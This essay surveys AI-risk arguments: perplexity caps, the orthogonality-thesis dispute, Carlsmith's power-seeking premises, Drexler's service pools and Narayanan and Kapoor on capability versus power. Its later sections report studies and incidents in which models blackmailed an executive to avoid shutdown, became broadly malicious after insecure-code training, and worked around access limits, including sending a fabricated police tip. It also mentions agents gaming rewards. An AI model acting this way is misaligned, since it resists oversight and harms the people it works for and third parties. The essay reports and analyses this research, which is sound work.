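Ivanov estimated how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss. He and his colleagues fitted a formula to 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to predict a model's score on Epoch AI's index from its perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 per cent of the 13.3-point annual rise in the best scores among such models. A limit on perplexity would therefore at most cut the speed of progress roughly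 in half. The 52 per cent figure could be anywhere from 35 to 75 per cent, and it might be higher if companies that could no longer improve pretraining put all their effort into other improvements. Ivanov adds that halving the speed might still be better than not slowing progress at all, or might even be the right amount.

OpenAI's figures suggest the importance of pretraining has varied. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexities although they were released almost three years apart, so nearly all the progress between them came from other kinds of training. Since GPT-5.3, pretraining has improved quickly again. A regulator who relied on perplexity would have seen hardly any progress while models were learning to reason at length.

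Perplexity is also a poor match for OpenAI's stated aim of limiting how capable AI becomes *relative to people*, because it compares a model with a text, not with a person. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short comment on OpenAI's article, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh, since OpenAI does propose conditions for passing each threshold, but it has not explained how a value such as 0.70 corresponds to a level of human ability.

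Kaplan would track perplexity but add other measures: how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A rule could use these measures without combining them into a single score, by requiring a company to pause when any one of them passed its threshold. Similarly, a bridge inspector closes a bridge if either the cables or the foundations are unsafe, rather than averaging their condition. Someone would still have to choose the thresholds, but would not have to decide how to weigh skill at evading monitoring against skill at mathematics.

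## Whether the risk argument uses the word in two senses

The definition of superintelligence doesn't require a single scale, but an argument about superintelligence can still fail if the word "intelligence" changes meaning partway through. Consider the argument that feathers are light, nothing light is dark, and therefore no feathers are dark. The conclusion doesn't follow, because "light" means "not heavy" in the first premise and "not dark" in the second. Philosophers call this mistake *equivocation*. Russell and Mitchell seemed to use "intelligence" in different senses in their debate. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that people who warn about AI use the word in two senses within a single argument.

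### The charge

The two philosophers reconstruct the argument like this:

1. People could realistically build superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it (the *singularity claim*).
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals (the orthogonality thesis).
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) introduces the orthogonality thesis by picturing a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is only a means to something else. According to the thesis, more or less every point on the graph represents a possible agent. A brilliant machine could want nothing except to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible. "More or less" allows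 for a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Müller and Cannon think that the argument's two premises, the singularity claim and the orthogonality thesis, are both true, but in different senses of "intelligence". They read the singularity claim as being about *general* intelligence, because Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers virtually all cognitive domains. That sounds like a better version of the human mind, which can reflect on its goals. The orthogonality thesis is about *instrumental* intelligence, or skill at finding means, which is roughly what Bostrom says he means by the word. Even if general intelligence includes the instrumental kind, Müller and Cannon argue, the thesis would be true only of the instrumental part of a superintelligent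 mind.

In their view, it doesn't help to use one sense throughout. They consider two of the four possible combinations inconsistent, though they add a question mark to each:

| | Orthogonality thesis | Existential risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instrumental intelligence | Consistent | Inconsistent? |
| General intelligence | Inconsistent? | Consistent |

Müller and Cannon base their doubt about combining general intelligence with the orthogonality thesis on human experience. Someone brought up to count sand could ask whether it was worth doing, decide that it wasn't, and stop. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a mind far better than ours at nearly everything couldn't do the same.

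Müller and Cannon also doubt that instrumental intelligence is enough for existential risk. AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, is superhuman at pursuing its goal, but nobody fears it because it has no information about the world beyond the board. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro imagined a chess computer that realises it would win more often if it had more computing power, a secure supply of electricity and a way to avoid being switched off. To realise this, the computer has to consider the world outside the game. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They think a machine would have to resemble the general to endanger humanity. But they write that the line "seems to be arbitrary" if such a machine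 could conclude that it should kill everyone to improve its chances at Go, yet could never conclude that some things are more important than winning at Go.

### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), arguing that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligence could reason about ethics better than people do, since ethics is one of the domains of interest. But he doesn't think this would normally change its goals.

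Suppose a machine has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would produce. If it expects to make a trillion paperclips by keeping its current goal and a thousand by giving it up, it will keep its current goal. Bostrom therefore thinks agents with almost any final goal will try to protect that goal from change.

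The machine will still give up its goal if doing so produces more paperclips. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI captures it and orders it to make preserving ecosystems its goal. If it refuses, the other AI will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If it obeys, the other AI will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. Obeying leaves far more paperclips, so the machine rewrites its goal.

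Häggström had already collected such cases with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020). The cases refute a strong version of the thesis, that any level of intelligence and any goal are compatible in every environment, but not a weak version, that each such pair is compatible in at least one environment.

Häggström also answers the charge of arbitrariness, by distinguishing two senses of "accessible". In the first, a thought is accessible to a machine if the machine can consider it, and every thought that people can have is accessible to a superintelligence. In the second, a thought is accessible if the machine can come to believe it. Intelligence makes some beliefs less accessible in this second sense because they are false, such as the belief that the moon is made of green cheese. To a machine that cares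 only about Go, "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", so the statement that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal, is also false. The machine rejects the statement because it is intelligent.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the paperclip machine couldn't look beyond its narrow view and see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have been a true paperclip maximiser, because its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He later admitted that this answer is slightly circular, since it assumes that a very intelligent agent can have a stable final goal, which is part of what his critics doubt.

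The reply also works best for a machine with one clearly defined goal. Häggström suspects that people change their goals partly because they are confused about what they want. A language model trained on human writing, then on people's ratings and then on thousands of separate tasks may have equally confused goals, so reflection could change its behaviour a good deal, though not necessarily for the better.

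### Müller's answers to critics

Cannon posted the paper on an online forum where many people worry about AI risk, and Müller answered some of the comments. One reader objected that hardly anyone believes a superintelligence *would* be out of human control, and that most people who worry say only that it *could* be. Müller agreed that the argument might not need the stronger claim.

Another reader tried to show that a person could think like the Go machine. Suppose a woman learns that everyone she loves is in a secret prison and that she is living in a simulation, where the other "people" feel nothing. She has to play white in a game of Go. If she wins, her loved ones will go free, and if she loses, they will be tortured forever. She would bribe her opponent, protect her own life and seize any power that might help. She would understand that winning by superior play is more honourable, but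 she wouldn't care. The example shows that someone can think about far more than the board and still care only about the result of the game. But she cares about the result for the sake of real people, so the example doesn't show that a general intelligence could value winning at Go for its own sake.

Several readers pointed out that under the orthogonality thesis, an agent can consider any idea, provided that the idea need not change its final goals. Müller replied that on his and Cannon's interpretation, the thesis means that an agent cannot consider whether a world full of pleasure is better than a world full of pain. That is a much stronger claim than Bostrom's, which is about what agents want. Bostrom even mentions agents that have final goals about their own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion.

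Müller also restated the argument so that its main premise is that there is a realistic prospect of a superintelligent AI that is out of human control *and* can have any goals. If that is true, there is an existential risk. This version is valid, and "intelligence" can't change its meaning between premises because a single premise now describes a single system. Müller still objected that perhaps no system could fit the whole description. That objection is about what minds can be like, and whether it is right doesn't depend on what "intelligence" means.

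When readers asked why reflection should make a machine less dangerous, Müller said that he and Cannon had assumed the results of reflection would not be random. He thought the crucial question was whether they would resemble the results of human moral reflection. His critics answered that a machine could reflect in an orderly way and still reach conclusions that are terrible for people. One added that humans, who are generally intelligent, have devoted themselves to goals as different as proving Fermat's last theorem and exterminating other peoples.

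### A moral expert that doesn't care

The dispute therefore depends on whether a system could reason about ethics as well as any philosopher without being motivated by that reasoning. Suppose that engineers build a machine with two parts. One part predicts what the wisest moral philosophers would say about any plan after long thought. The other part makes plans and ranks them by how many games of Go they are likely to win. The planner often uses the predictor to identify plans that will make people angry. If someone asks the machine whether it may kill people to win at Go, it explains why this would be wrong better than any professor could. It can also explain why winning at Go is a poor goal to live for, but it still ranks plans by how many games they are likely to win.

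The engineers could instead make the planner choose whichever plan the philosophers would most approve of. The machine would know exactly as much about ethics as before, but now it would behave well. This description seems consistent, so moral expertise alone doesn't determine a system's goals.

Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, makes the same point against Müller and Cannon. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from the ability to reason about morality. Philosophers have long discussed *amoralists*, people who may give excellent ethical advice but feel no inclination to follow it, and Dung suggests that psychopaths may be real examples. Müller and Cannon consider moral insight without moral motivation, and answer that anyone who relies on it has to defend it, and would then no longer need the thesis. But the thesis allows for systems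 that have the insight and lack the motivation.

A *moral realist*, who believes there are objective moral truths, could agree with all of this. The machine might know that killing is wrong in the same way it knows the date of the French Revolution. According to Häggström, realism would make a superintelligence moral only if two further claims were true: that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover the moral truths, and that knowing them compels it to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 per cent of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards realism, but only about 41 per cent did so for *internalism*, the view that moral judgements necessarily come with some motivation.

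A strict internalist would say that a machine that condemns killing and then turns everyone into paperclips doesn't sincerely judge killing to be wrong, and only uses the words. Dung replies that this is not reassuring, because it changes how we should describe such a machine but doesn't make it impossible.

Immanuel Kant would have objected to how the case is set up, because he thought reason does more than find means to ends. In his view, a rational agent asks whether everyone could act on the principle it is about to follow, and recognising that they couldn't gives it a motive to refrain. A Kantian would therefore say that the Go machine isn't fully rational. Bostrom can accept this, because he deliberately wrote about intelligence rather than rationality. He cites the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday, and so would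 choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. Parfit considered this irrational, but the man could still be very good at predicting and planning. A machine without Kant's kind of reason might likewise plan better than all the people trying to stop it.

A Kantian could offer reassurance only by claiming that no system could become so good at planning without also becoming sensitive to moral reasons. This is close to Mitchell's prediction that broad competence brings values with it. The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung quotes, suggests that learning to respond to moral features of the world and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other, and he cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a related argument. It calls paperclip scenarios "highly unrealistic" because evolved intelligence is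 full of values, since what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. But even if values always guide learning, they may not include any concern for other people. A tiger's learning also depends on its needs, and tigers are still dangerous to people.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, suggested an intermediate possibility to Häggström. One can think of a system that revises its goals as following a path through the goals it might have. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the path can end at almost any of them, whereas under the Tall Order it always ends at the one that morality prescribes. Armstrong's possibility is that the path can end at only a limited number of goals, some good for people and some bad. Developers would then have to make sure that a system starts on a path to one of the good ones.

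Even if the Tall Order is true, humanity might not be safe. Häggström recalls a passage in which Bostrom considers the possibility that only pleasure is objectively good. A perfectly moral superintelligence might then convert all available matter, including human bodies, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Häggström doubts the Tall Order but doesn't rule it out, and treats it as a reason to lower one's estimate of the risk. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that it is true and removes the danger completely, and that the risk is otherwise 10 per cent. The overall risk is then 0.7 × 0.1, or 7 per cent.

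### The argument without the word

Some defenders of the orthogonality thesis also dislike the word "intelligence". *General purpose intelligence*, an essay in support of the thesis, concedes that it has too many connotations and that "efficiency" or "instrumental rationality" would be better. One of these connotations, morality, may make AI seem *less* dangerous. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe an unspoken assumption that AI systems will become more moral as they become more "intelligent".

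The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith restated the argument in a way that hardly depends on the word at all. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses "intelligence" only as a convenient name for abilities such as planning, learning and communicating, and invites anyone who objects to substitute the list. The argument is about systems with three properties:

- *Advanced capability:* the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
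- *Agentic planning:* it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- *Strategic awareness:* those models are good enough to show, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.

A system with these properties doesn't have to be superintelligent, or even as good as people at everything. AlphaGo plans agentically, but it is superhuman only at a board game and has no strategic awareness. These limits explain why it isn't a threat, without distinguishing two kinds of intelligence. Strategic awareness also covers the ability that Müller and Cannon's general has and their foot soldier lacks. A system has strategic awareness if it can predict, about as accurately as a person could, what would follow from trying to stop people from switching it off, and uses such predictions in its plans. It doesn't also have to revise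 its objectives.

Carlsmith then sets out six premises about what will happen by 2070, each of which assumes that the ones before it are true. The percentages are Carlsmith's rough estimates from 2021:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build such systems (65 per cent).
2. There will be strong incentives to build and use them (80 per cent).
3. It will be much harder to build ones that would never seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to use (40 per cent).
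4. Some systems in use will seek power in ways that do enormous harm, for example more than a trillion dollars' worth of damage (65 per cent).
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40 per cent).
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe (95 per cent).

Multiplying these gives the probability that all six are true:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

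By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised the overall estimate from about 5 per cent to more than 10.

This version keeps the singularity claim but splits it into parts. Carlsmith treats loss of control as something that may or may not happen after people begin to use the systems, rather than assuming it from the start. Much less of the orthogonality thesis remains. The argument now requires only that a system could have the three properties and still have objectives that conflict with what people want, not that it could have *any* goal. How often this would happen depends on how systems are trained, which researchers can investigate.

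Müller and Cannon's objection is also still a reason to think that safe systems may be easier to build than Carlsmith supposes. If systems usually acquire good values as they become capable of strategic planning, his estimate of 40 per cent for the difficulty of building safe ones is far too high. The claim about power-seeking is open to doubt as well. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds "at least an element of truth" in the idea that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but thinks it may not help much in predicting what an agent will do.

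*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) analyses an argument that avoids the word "intelligence" even more simply. The argument has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. It does not equivocate about intelligence, but its second premise contains nearly everything that Müller, Cannon and Häggström disagree about. Carlsmith's version makes it easier to see where they disagree.

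### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

In 2021, Carlsmith thought that existing systems lacked agentic planning, strategic awareness or both, and that an automated economy might not need systems with both. Developers now sell agents that plan and act for hours, so there is now little doubt about the incentives to build agentic planners. It is less clear whether any system meets Carlsmith's condition for advanced capability, which requires a system, or several working together, to automate a task such as scientific research almost completely. AI systems can settle famous mathematical problems, but they fell short on Epoch AI's own research tasks.

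There is also evidence of models recognising a moral objection and ignoring it. In 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere tested 16 models in invented companies. In one scenario, the model read company emails showing that an executive was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Some models tried to blackmail him, in up to 96 per cent of runs. Several attempted the blackmail after writing in their reasoning that it was unethical.

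The researchers had designed the scenario to leave the models few other options, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always reliably show how it reached a decision. One model also resorted to blackmail far less often when it wrote that it was probably in a test than when it wrote that the situation was real. The experiment therefore can't show how often models would do such things in ordinary use. But it shows that today's models can produce the correct moral judgement and act against it, much as the imaginary Go machine does. The models also used what they knew about the executive to try to stay in operation, which takes at least some strategic awareness.

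Another experiment from 2025 bears on how closely values and abilities are connected. Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The examples never mentioned ethics. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to about 20 per cent of a set of unrelated questions, such as that AI should enslave human beings. The original model gave no malicious answers to them. The effect disappeared when the examples made clear that the user wanted insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class.

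The retrained model could still write programs and hold a conversation, so a little training can make a model's apparent values much worse without removing its general abilities. This counts against the idea that competence keeps a model's values stable. But bad behaviour in one area spread to many others, which suggests that a model's values are connected *to one another*. That could help developers if good behaviour spreads the same way.

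Dung draws a similar conclusion from reinforcement learning, in which the same method can train a system to pursue almost any reward. Systems that play video games sometimes collect points endlessly, for example by going round in circles, without playing the game as intended. Dung leaves open whether training on just any reward could give a system the wide range of abilities that a superintelligence would have. Language models acquire most of their abilities by predicting what people write, and this may favour some goals over others.

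### Whether the equivocation is fatal

Müller and Cannon are right that Bostrom uses "intelligence" in two senses. He describes superintelligence as performance in virtually all domains, which includes ethics, but in the orthogonality thesis he defines intelligence as skill in finding means. One can repair the argument by using the broader sense in both premises, because a system that outperforms people in virtually every domain, including moral reasoning, can still have a dreadful goal unless something like the Tall Order is true. Müller and Cannon's objection succeeds only if a system that can judge goals also tends to give up bad ones, which they assume more than they argue for.

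The repaired argument supports a weaker conclusion, however. Bostrom presented the orthogonality thesis as a claim about what is possible in principle. It counters the view that a very intelligent machine would have to be good, but it gives no reason to expect that the machines people build will be bad. Support for that expectation has to come from how developers train these systems and what the systems then do.

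## Intelligence, agency and power

Carlsmith's argument applies only to systems that make plans and carry them out. Someone who hears a machine called intelligent may assume that it does this, because the most intelligent things anyone has met are people, and each person is a single being with aims. They may also assume that more intelligence brings more power, because people dominate other animals. Eric Drexler has disputed that an intelligent system must be a single being, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute that intelligence is what brings power.

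### Drexler's pool of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that people picture advanced AI as a mind because the only advanced intelligence they know belongs to minds. Researchers who take care to avoid anthropomorphism (attributing human traits to something without evidence that it has them) still usually model AI as a rational agent that chooses actions to bring about its preferred outcomes. That model began as an idealised description of human decision-makers. It leaves out human values and emotions but keeps what Drexler calls a "mind-shaped slot". Bostrom had warned that human minds are only a tiny cluster among all possible minds, and Drexler responds that minds are a tiny cluster among all possible intelligent systems.

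In a later essay, *Why intelligence isn’t a thing*, Drexler calls intelligence "a resource, not an entity". Some models solve mathematical problems and others design proteins. They can pass tasks to one another, and each can run in millions of copies. Drexler sees no sign that these models will merge into a single being, and thinks that people who talk about what "the AI" will do are confusing machines with humans.

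He traces part of the confusion to learning. People can hardly do a job without learning from it, so they expect an intelligent machine to keep changing as it works. But developers can separate learning from doing, much as Chollet separates intelligence from the skill it produces. A thousand self-driving cars can send their recordings to one development centre, where engineers train a new version, test it and install it in every car, and no car changes between updates. Training also uses rewards to shape what a system does, but the finished system works without receiving any. Drexler thinks this separation makes advanced AI easier to control, because people can test a fixed version before they rely on it.

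The separation is less complete in today's agents, because the notes an agent writes to a file can affect what it does a week later. Testers can examine the weights before release but not the notes the agent will write afterwards.

### How a pool differs from an agent

Suppose that a city wants a new bridge. It could use a pool of models:

1. One model turns the council's wishes into a specification.
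2. Several models propose designs that meet it.
3. Other models look for faults in the designs, and another predicts what residents will dislike.
4. The council and its engineers choose a design, and another model drafts the contracts.

Each copy stops after delivering its work. No model has the task of getting the bridge built, and people decide what happens between the steps.

The city could instead give a single agent the instruction "get the bridge built". The agent would work out what needed doing, keep notes for months, order surveys and write to suppliers. It might use the same models as the pool, so the two systems could be equally capable, but the agent's goal covers the whole project. The council loses a day's work if it switches off a model that looks for faults, whereas switching off the agent may mean the bridge is never built. An effective plan for building the bridge might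 therefore include ways to keep the agent from being switched off.

One might think that a pool of rational agents must behave like one big rational agent. Drexler points out that this doesn't follow. Suppose that three models rank designs A, B and C:

- The model that checks costs prefers A to B and B to C.
- The model that checks safety prefers B to C and C to A.
- The model that predicts residents' opinions prefers C to A and A to B.

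Each ranking is consistent, but if the city follows the majority, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to value A above B, B above C and C above A. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem therefore doesn't show that the pool as a whole has a goal, even if every part meets the theorem's conditions.

A pool can still end up pursuing a goal. A city that noticed its committee failing to reach decisions would probably appoint something to make the final decision, and if that were a model, it would be close to the agent that Drexler wanted to avoid. Similarly, each accountant or driver in a company does a limited job, but the company may pursue profit for decades and fight attempts to close it. According to Harvard (2025), the economist Glen Weyl says that corporations, democracies, religions and cultures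 already are superintelligences. Whether or not the word fits, they show that something can act towards a goal without being a single mind. Drexler thinks that the conditions for keeping agent-like behaviour out of a pool need more study, and that a pool could empower bad actors or help someone build a dangerous agent.

### What developers have built since 2019

Drexler expected AI to speed up its own development through ordinary research and engineering, without any program rewriting itself. This has largely happened. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code has written about 90 per cent of its own code. Its copies write code for a later version, which the company then releases, and don't alter themselves as they work.

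But Claude Code is also an agent. Drexler accepts in his essay that powerful agents are possible, but calls their value "surprisingly small", because he thinks other ways of organising AI are just as capable and easier to manage. The agents that developers now sell don't quite refute him, because a well-designed pool might do the same work, but they do show demand for systems that don't need a person between the steps. Someone who wants a program repaired overnight doesn't want to approve each stage, and someone who only wants to make money might pay a great deal for an agent that could earn it unsupervised.

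Developers also combine agents into teams, often with one agent dividing up a project and assigning the parts to others. The agents that used Centaur to develop psychological theories are an example. Such a team resembles Drexler's pool of specialists and critics, but the models make many of the decisions that he left to people. Separate agents can also share what they write. In the newsletter Import AI (2026), Jack Clark describes Moltbook, a website where AI agents post messages, as a "giant, shared, read/write scratchpad" and asks whether agents could use it to coordinate on a large scale. If they did, a copy that runs for only an hour could leave instructions for later copies, so a plan could continue even if each copy were stopped at the end of its task.

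The best recent evidence about how agents treat limits comes from Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The company found four kinds of unintended action by Claude:

- It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
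- It used URL shortening services, which replace a web address with a short one that redirects to it, to get around limits in the tool it used for fetching pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House, but judged the real-world impact minimal. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that one of the actions was sending the police an invented tip.

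These workarounds make sense as attempts to finish an assigned task when something was in the way, so they are little evidence of a machine with its own ambitions or a secret plan. But they also cast doubt on the idea that a model with a limited task will use only limited means. An employee who is sent to fetch a file and finds the cabinet locked will normally come back and ask, whereas Claude sometimes tried to get around the obstacle.

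Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it reported in July and September. In its September assessment, it found that even in those incidents Claude kept to the exercises it was given and sometimes tried to stop. Each incident involved a single copy of Claude, which never tried to coordinate with other agents or hide what it had done. But when the researchers edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, although it acknowledged that real harm was now more likely.

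So far, Drexler is right that capable systems need not merge into one being with lasting aims. But he overestimated how far developers would limit systems to bounded tasks, and a bounded task gives less protection than one might expect.

### Capability and power

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor divide the idea of superintelligence into capability and power. They define power as "the ability to modify one's environment" and argue that anyone studying AI's effects on the world should focus on power rather than intelligence. In their view, humans owe their power to technology and institutions more than to biology. Like Chilson and Schwitzgebel, they reject the idea that species can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence.

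People's power often doesn't match their capability. A brilliant lawyer in prison can do very little, while a mediocre finance minister can change the lives of millions. Slides by Narayanan, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example from medicine. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because machines would be better at the job within five years. Forecasters still expect the number of radiologists to grow for decades. Narayanan suggests that this is because a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. He doesn't think the explanation is that someone has found something radiologists do better than AI.

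Yudkowsky and Soares start from the comparison that Narayanan and Kapoor reject. In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to their book, they point out that in thirty years humans have won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry and chimpanzees have won none. They use the word "intelligence" for whatever it is about human brains that lets people build particle accelerators and run military campaigns, even though nobody understands it well. They think machines that outperform people at science, strategy and manipulation would be no less dangerous to people who can't define intelligence, just as a forest fire burns people who know nothing about the chemistry of combustion.

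The timing of human history is evidence against explaining the difference by brains alone. People have had brains much like ours for well over 100,000 years, but they have farmed for only about 12,000 and had an industrial economy for less than 300. Someone with the brain of a prize-winning chemist would not have made the same discoveries in the Stone Age. However, chimpanzees have lived near human technology for a long time without learning to use much of it. A child born to Stone Age parents and raised today could presumably study chemistry, unlike a chimpanzee raised in the same house.

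Power may therefore depend on brains and technology together, as the area of a rectangle depends on its width and height, so it may be a mistake to ask which of the two it comes from. If two rectangles have the same width, only their heights can explain why one is bigger. Similarly, people in different centuries have nearly the same brains, so technology and institutions explain most of the difference in their power. People and chimpanzees in the same century differ in their brains, which may help explain why people are more powerful. Carlsmith takes a position between the two sides and attributes people's power to their cognitive abilities combined with the culture and technology they inherit and create. He adds that the brain has strict limits on its energy, size and signalling speed that computers need not share.

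### A small group with better tools

In November 1532, about 170 Spaniards under Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa at Cajamarca, in what is now Peru. His army of tens of thousands was camped nearby. The Spaniards had horses, steel swords and a few guns. They killed thousands of Atahualpa's mostly unarmed attendants and lost hardly anyone.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view explains this well. The Spaniards owed their advantage to equipment that other people had developed over centuries and to institutions that could send an expedition across an ocean, not to being a more intelligent species. Their victory also depended on surprise, and their later conquests depended on a recent Inca civil war, epidemics and many thousands of local allies.

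The case doesn't refute Yudkowsky and Soares, because they compare creatures with different abilities. It also supports part of their argument. A group does not need to outnumber its opponents if it has tools they have never seen, so machines that could invent much better tools might not need to outnumber people. But the Spaniards arrived with their weapons already made. A machine with only a design for a weapon would still need materials, a factory and probably people willing to help.

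The aftermath of the battle distinguishes the two views better than the battle itself. Within about four years, Inca rebels were riding captured Spanish horses. They could close part of the gap because they had the same ability to learn as the Spanish, whereas chimpanzees who captured a horse would have gained nothing. People would be closer to the Incas' position if they could understand and use whatever AI systems invented, and closer to the chimpanzees' if the inventions were too complicated or arrived too quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep up because they can use AI themselves. That requires AI systems that actually help their users, which is part of what Yudkowsky and Soares doubt.

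*AI is Not Normal Technology* considers a related objection by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, that the most powerful people in the world are not the most intelligent. It answers that powerful people hire intelligent ones, and that an AI system could hire people or other AI systems. This is true, but it also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because a government that hires physicists to build a bomb controls the bomb without having the physicists' ability.

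### Ability, autonomy and access

Sienicki and Sienicki (October 2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, reject the idea that danger simply rises with intelligence. To analyze how an AI system might cause a catastrophe by its own actions, they consider several conditions separately, including capability, autonomy (how far the system acts without people's decisions), access to tools and the outside world, persistence over time, strategic competence and weak safeguards. They don't multiply these into a single risk score, because different kinds of catastrophe depend on different conditions; a person can misuse a system that has very little autonomy, for example. They also insist that each step from an initial failure to human extinction needs its own evidence, which brilliant performance on a cognitive task can't supply.

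The distinction between intelligence and power helps explain what Anthropic did in October, when, Rijo reports, it cut off web access in all its internal tests. Claude was as intelligent as before, but it had less power in those tests because it could no longer submit a form to a government website.

But the same incidents show that the conditions can affect one another. Claude reached data behind a restriction because it was able to find a way around it, so its ability gave it access that nobody had intended. A restriction that stops one model may not stop a more capable one. Sienicki and Sienicki describe this problem as a gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control:

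*G*(*t*) = *C*_AI(*t*) − *C*_control(*t*)

They warn that there are no agreed units for capability or control, so the formula is only a way of organising questions. Even a growing gap might be harmless. If capability rose from 10 to 20 on an imaginary scale while control rose from 30 to 35, the gap (capability minus control) would grow from −20 to −15, but control would still exceed capability.

Access also limits how much a faster mind can achieve. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine AI doing research thousands of times faster than the best human scientists. Suppose a project takes ten months of thinking and ten months of building and testing equipment. If a machine does the thinking a thousand times faster, that part takes about seven hours, but the project still takes ten months, half as long as before. The machine could shorten it further by designing better experiments or getting more laboratories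 to work in parallel. This limit hardly applies in mathematics, which needs no laboratory and where AI systems have had some of their most impressive successes.

### What would count as evidence

The table shows what would support or weaken each position. Some entries are inferences from the arguments, because not all the writers propose tests.

| Position | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
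| --- | --- | --- |
| Drexler: a pool of bounded services can replace agents | Such pools match agents at long, open-ended work without costing more | Agents remain clearly better at it, or pools begin to pursue goals that nobody gave them |
| Narayanan and Kapoor: technology and institutions matter more than intelligence | Much more capable models change little until organisations adapt to them | A system uses its abilities to gain money, computers or influence that nobody meant it to have |
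| Yudkowsky and Soares: far superior abilities bring power | Systems that outdo people at science and strategy also overcome the limits people set | Such systems work for years with few restrictions and people can still reliably stop them |

On this reading, the October incidents are evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's position, but only slight evidence, because Claude gained access to some data and a server, which is much less than lasting control of anything important.

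Narayanan matches each stage in the spread of a technology with its own kind of evidence. Benchmarks measure what models can do. Uplift studies, which compare people working with and without AI, show whether products help. Surveys show who has started to use the products, and economic statistics show whether organisations have changed. He points out that an AI system can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. He also cites a study from August 2024 in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours.

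*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about the technology they are adopting. This is a good answer to anyone who infers from adoption statistics that AI is weak, but a weaker one to Narayanan and Kapoor, who think institutions help determine how much power a technology has. Still, the statistics describe systems that people chose to adopt, so they can't show what a system could do against people's wishes.

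Experiments can more directly test Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI is in no useful sense more intelligent than "people acting with the help of AI". *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that this is almost true by construction, since any improvement in the AI also counts as an improvement in the team. A test can avoid this problem by removing the person from the team and checking whether the results get worse. In chess, Kasparov argued from 1998 until at least 2017 that a person working with a computer could beat the strongest computer alone. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the person had stopped being useful by about 2013.

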